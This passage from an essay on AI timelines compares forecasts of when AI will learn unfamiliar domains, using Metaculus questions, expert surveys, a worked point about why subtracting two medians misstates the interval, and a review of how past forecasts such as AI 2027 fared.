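Kokotajlo went further and said that limitations such as data inefficiency would "melt away relatively quickly" once progress accelerated, and that AI would learn quickly and flexibly from all sorts of experience. That would be T2, or very close to it, but faster research alone isn't enough to support his conclusion, because software-only acceleration leaves outside data roughly fixed, and Reed says learning a new trade requires outside data.

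### Separate questions, separate evidence

A forecaster can multiply the two probabilities. Let A be software-only acceleration within three years, and let B be the arrival of a dynamic-domain AI soon after it. Leaving aside other routes to T2,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

Someone who thinks acceleration is 55% likely, and 90% likely to lead to mastery if it happens, puts the chance of both at about 50%. Someone who accepts the same 55% but shares Reed's doubts might give the second step only 25%, which brings the total down to 14%. A third person who gives acceleration 15% and the second step 90% gets almost the same total. The last two people agree about when T2 might come but disagree about how likely each step is, so different news would change their minds.

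To settle whether AI speeds up research, an outside group would need permission to publish how much computing power a company gives to experiments and how fast its models improve. Partway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion on it. A company could also pick some new projects at random and run them without AI for a few months. It would have to assign the projects rather than ask for volunteers to avoid the problem that spoiled METR's later trial. Epoch AI's test would be much more informative with ten unseen papers instead of one and human teams given the same 3,000 hours.

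Even a convincing result there wouldn't show that the loop will keep going. To test that, a company could give one automated research group a fixed amount of computing power and measure whether each doubling of efficiency takes more or less time than the last. Three or four doublings might be enough to tell.

We need a different measurement to tell whether faster research leads to mastery of unrelated domains. Anthropic's index mostly reflects well-specified tasks, and METR considers the link to broader real-world ability uncertain. The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 is better evidence, because models from several companies improved while research seemed to be speeding up at Anthropic. But the ARC-AGI-3 games are small and give immediate feedback.

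A more useful test would give every new model the insurer's unfamiliar claims, or something like them, and count how many it must handle before it does as well as a person with the same experience. The testers would need a new kind of claim each time so that developers couldn't prepare for it. If the count fell from 3,000 claims to 1,000 and then to 300 over three generations, with the drops coming faster as research sped up, that trend would support Kokotajlo's expectation that data inefficiency will disappear. If models improved quickly on the index but still needed 3,000 claims, faster research would be producing better cross-domain AI without bringing T2 much closer.

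## Published forecasts of the two dates, and how past forecasts did

Nobody has counted how many unfamiliar cases each new model needs, so forecasters have no trend in that number to extend towards T2. Nobody seems to have asked a large group of forecasters about T1 and T2 in those terms either. The nearest substitute is a pair of questions that opened on the forecasting site Metaculus in 2020.

### The Metaculus pair

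The questions are *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) and Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*. About 1,800 people have answered the first and 1,900 the second. *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?*, a forum post comparing the two, lists what a system must do to qualify.

| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test that can include images and audio |
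| Language and knowledge | 90% on a hard version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of language and common sense | At least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a large set of questions from many fields |
| Mathematics or coding | Match the 75th percentile of students on the SAT maths section, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams | Solve 90% of interview-level programming problems with a single answer to each |
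| Other | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Control a robot that assembles a detailed model Ferrari from written instructions |

In a Turing test, a judge holds a conversation and tries to tell whether the other party is a person or a machine. In the adversarial version, judges ask questions meant to expose a machine.

Weakly general AI is a rough stand-in for T1, because a system has to do well on four unrelated tests that its developers know about in advance. General AI is a stand-in for T2 mainly because it includes a two-hour Turing test. That gives a judge time to explain a newly invented board game, play it several times and see whether the other party improves. A system that could only do what its developers had prepared it for would probably fail the test.

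These criteria match T1 and T2 only loosely, though. Developers could prepare a system for the exam questions, the programming problems and the model car, so three of the four criteria for general AI have little to do with T2. The car also makes the date depend on progress in robotics. The weak criteria limit how much the system can practise the Atari game and the SAT, whereas T1 sets no limit on experience.

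Both questions also count only systems that somebody has tested and publicly announced. This probably explains why the median forecast for weakly general AI is still in the future, even though AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem. Few researchers have much reason to test a leading model on a classic Atari game and an old-fashioned Turing test.

In a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, Hadshar gives the October 2022 medians as 2028 and 2040. The later figures below come directly from Metaculus.

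| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI | Gap between medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | 12 years |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 68 months |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | 56 months |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 38 months |

The gap between the two dates has shrunk by about three quarters in four years, but not always because forecasters expected general AI sooner. Between October 2025 and June 2026, it shrank mostly because they moved their forecast for weakly general AI eight months later. The forecast for general AI moved much closer only after that, when the median became 27 months earlier between June and October.

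By early December the Metaculus median for general AI was 15 April 2030, almost the same as the 4 April 2030 it had given in February 2025. In between, the median had slipped to 2033. Because it moved by three years and back again in less than two years, it is an unreliable basis for measuring an interval that may itself be only about three years long.

*After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021), also on Metaculus, is about the interval itself, from weak AGI to the first superintelligent AI. In October 2026 the median was 28.1 months, but the middle half of the distribution ran from 8 months to almost ten years. That median is shorter than the 38-month gap between the other two medians, even though superintelligence should take at least as long as general AI.

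The forum post had reported the same discrepancy earlier, when subtracting the medians gave 57 months and the direct question gave about 26. Its readers suggested that the direct question's forecasters, of whom there are only 357, may think differently from the others, and that people forget to update old answers. The post also left open which definition of weak AGI the direct question used. But one reader pointed out that the numbers could differ even if the same people answered all three questions consistently.

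### Why two medians don't give the interval

Suppose a forecaster thinks that three futures are equally likely.

| Future | T1 | T2 | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| New trades turn out to be hard to learn | 2027 | 2033 | 6 years |
| Automated research quickly finds a better learner | 2028 | 2029 | 1 year |
| AI progress stalls for years, then resumes | 2036 | 2038 | 2 years |
| **Median** | **2028** | **2033** | **2 years** |

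Subtracting the median for T1 from the median for T2 gives five years, but the median interval is only two. None of the three futures has an interval of five years, because the two median dates come from different futures. In general,

median(T2 − T1) ≠ median(T2) − median(T1).

The difference between the average T1 and the average T2 equals the average interval. In the example, the average T1 is a third of the way through 2030, the average T2 is exactly three years later, and the average interval is also three years. But a few very late dates can dominate an average, and it has no finite value if the forecaster thinks T2 might never come.

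The problem disappears once T1 has a known date, because subtracting a fixed date shifts every possible T2 equally. Someone who accepts that T1 passed in autumn 2026 can subtract that date from a median for T2. If the Metaculus date of April 2030 is a fair proxy for T2, the median interval is about three and a half years. Someone who thinks T1 requires AI to do whole jobs still has two uncertain dates, so they can't calculate the median interval this way.

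A better survey would ask forecasters directly about the interval, with an agreed event marking each end. For example, it could ask, "If Fable 5.2 counts as the first cross-domain AI, how many months after its release will an AI system first outperform people with equal experience in six domains chosen after the system's developer has handed it over?" Each forecaster should give 10%, 50% and 90% points, and a separate probability that it will never happen. Without these, a long median could mean that a forecaster thinks it will probably take ten years, or that they think it will either take two years or never happen.

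The same people should then answer again under different assumptions about research speed. METR (2025) tried similar questions in a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, estimated how much AI progress would accelerate under several hypothetical conditions, and how this would affect society. Forecasters could likewise estimate the interval assuming that AI research becomes five times as fast, and again assuming that it stays at its present speed. Kokotajlo's answer should change enormously between the two, and Reed's much less, because Reed thinks the delay comes from gathering experience outside the laboratory.

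### Panels and surveys with later dates

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The experts give AGI a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2039 and a 75% chance by the end of 2065.

These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI by a given year is

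P(by year) = 0.8 × P(by year, given that it comes before 2100).

This reaches 50% when the second probability is 62.5%, halfway between 50% and 75%. Halfway between 2050 and 2065 is about 2057, so the experts' overall median is roughly seven years later than the headline date. Their chance of AGI by 2039 is 20%.

The panel's definition requires a commercially available system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the occupation's useful non-physical tasks. The system also can't cost more than five times as much as human labour. The date is when more than half the panel would agree that such a system exists, so it includes the time needed to convince them.

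Like the job test for TED-AI, this definition covers only existing occupations, so a prepared system could satisfy it without reaching T2. A system could also reach T2 before satisfying the definition, because it might learn new occupations faster than people but still need years to master the last few where feedback is slow. A single exception would postpone the panel's date. The 2050 median is therefore best read as a forecast of when AI will be able to do almost all office work.

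The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, before the summer's rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores and before the Navier–Stokes result. Experts also expected that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete software tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a model that had already reached 3.1 hours.

Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, ten years earlier than the experts' headline date for AGI, although full automation sounds harder to achieve than AGI as they define it. Metaculus's forecast is another decade earlier. At the early end of the range, the AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028, and Patel expects AI to match top experts in every field by 2030.

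The biggest difference is within a single survey, published in 2024, in which AI researchers gave 2047 for AI that can do every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. AI Impacts defines the first milestone as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second is reached when machines *could be built* to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people.

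The second date should be no later than the first. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that does every task better and more cheaply could also do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation also requires businesses to deploy the technology, but the definition requires only that the machines could be built. Some researchers may still have pictured a world without jobs, and found that much harder to imagine than a very capable machine. AI Impacts asked different people each question, so nobody had to reconcile the two answers.

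The 69-year difference between forecasts for two descriptions of nearly the same ability is longer than almost anyone's estimate of the interval between T1 and T2. If one survey described T1 as a list of tasks and T2 as a list of occupations, most of the apparent interval could come from the wording. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, argues for combining the answers to both wordings and showing how widely individuals differ. This would represent researchers' beliefs better than quoting 2047 alone, as people often do.

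The wording also affected how much forecasts changed. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date for every task moved 13 years earlier, and the median date for every occupation moved 48 years earlier. That both moved earlier is decent evidence that researchers had come to expect faster progress, but neither number reliably measures how much faster.

### How recent forecasts turned out

In October 2026 Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies had mostly been slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what these leaders said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

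He also scored himself. He had expected faster progress than most people, and the results were still often ahead of him.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task done with 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
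| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| First solution of an unsolved maths problem such as a Millennium problem | AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054; Todd: 7% chance by the end of 2027 | September 2026 |

The most embarrassing forecast is in the last row, where a survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences gave a median date 28 years too late. In 2025, experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel were closer but still cautious. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or help substantially, by 2040. One early success can't prove a 60% forecast wrong, but people who expected a success so soon would have given a higher figure.

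Todd traces his mistakes to two causes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how scores rise. When ability improves steadily, a move from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a move from 10% to 20%, so someone who sees a two-point gain and expects another two points will make a forecast that is far too low.

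Other forecasters did better on a shorter horizon. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a survey whose typical respondent was a junior AI professional who expected human-level AI by 2040. The median forecast was mostly accurate on five benchmarks related to AI research. Respondents overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, predicting a score of 88% by the end of 2025 when the best was 81%, but they underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. So forecasters don't always underestimate AI, and people who work in the field may be quite good at predicting the next year of progress on tests they know well.

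### AI 2027 against events

*AI 2027*, the scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is easier to check than most forecasts because it contains many dated numbers. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated a pace for each number, where 100% means that events kept up with the scenario and 50% means that they moved half as fast. In February they put the overall pace at about 65%. A preliminary update in July raised it to about 75%, and Todd, citing the project's August update, gives a range of 70–90%.

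The individual predictions varied in accuracy. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. The scenario's qualitative predictions, such as AI agents that were impressive in theory but unreliable in practice, mostly came true on time. By September 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue was around $65 billion, well above the $38 billion the scenario had predicted for the largest AI company.

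Dividing the scenario's times by the pace gives new dates:

actual time = time in the scenario / pace.

In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would happen from about August 2027 to December 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly later on, so they moved the 65% range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, before new evidence arrived in 2026.

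The single percentage depends on how the predictions are combined. Averaging over categories of prediction gave between 58% and 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, and the median individual prediction was 84%. One result also depended on a mistake in a graph. The length of coding tasks was growing at 66% of the pace shown in the original graph, but at 104% of the pace the group's model should have produced. The group was grading its own predictions, but it disclosed these choices and picked a headline number near the unflattering end of the range.

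Progress on benchmarks was slower than the scenario predicted, but AI's contribution to speeding up AI progress may have been ahead of schedule. In February, Lifland and colleagues judged this kind of speed-up to be behind schedule. In November, they concluded from METR's estimate at Anthropic that it had already reached the level the scenario predicted for five months later. If both judgements were right, the scenario's most important measure went from behind schedule to ahead of it within nine months, but the November judgement depends on evidence that outsiders can't check.

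### Whether a good record says anything about T2

Nearly all the scored forecasts are about results on named tests, revenue or other measures that can rise without any system learning a new domain. They are good evidence of who understands the progress of cross-domain AI. Sarma and colleagues note that the field has no resolved AGI forecasts to calibrate the others against, so nobody has a track record of forecasting T2 itself.

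High benchmark scores also do little to decide between the main views of the interval, because even Reed expected them. Suppose someone starts out undecided between Reed and Kokotajlo, and thinks progress as fast as that of 2026 had an 80% chance of happening if Kokotajlo was right and a 60% chance if Reed was. After seeing the progress, this person should put Kokotajlo's chance at

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 57%,

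which is barely more than before. A result that Reed's view made unlikely, such as quick mastery of the insurer's new claims, would move the figure much further.

The record of past forecasts is a reason to doubt late dates for T2 that rest on a general sense that AI moves slowly. The researchers who forecast that AI would solve an unsolved maths problem in 2054 misjudged the pace of progress in a field where they should have had some feel for it. Their colleagues in the earlier survey, who chose 2047 for every task, probably had the same sense of the pace, so their date should get less weight. The expert panel's 2050 should be treated similarly. How much less weight is hard to say, because Todd's errors came from misreading trends and there is no trend for T2.

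Progress was faster than expected on tests with quick, clear scoring, but about as slow as expected in the wider economy. Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have had no large effect on economic output or employment by late 2026, and they were right. Shortening every forecast by the same factor would therefore be a mistake. The record suggests moving T2 earlier for new games and software, which have much in common with the tests, and leaving it nearer the original forecasts for work like the insurer's. The evidence for the later date is weak, however, because businesses take time to adopt even a technology that can already do the work.

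Company leaders' good forecasting record doesn't settle the matter either. Early in 2026, some of them predicted AGI within one to four years, according to Sarma and colleagues. If Todd's rule held over longer periods, AGI would arrive in one to twelve years, or roughly 2027 to 2038. But Todd derived the rule from forecasts about the next 18 months, when leaders could already see unreleased models and knew what their companies planned to train. They have no such advantage in predicting a learning method that nobody has found yet.

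Two forecasts about learning, Erdil's on Steam games and the video-game task in Marcus and Brundage's bet, fall due by the end of 2027. They would test forecasters only on the easier kind of new domain. To build a record on the harder kind, forecasters would need a similar question about unfamiliar paid work, with a deadline a year or two away.
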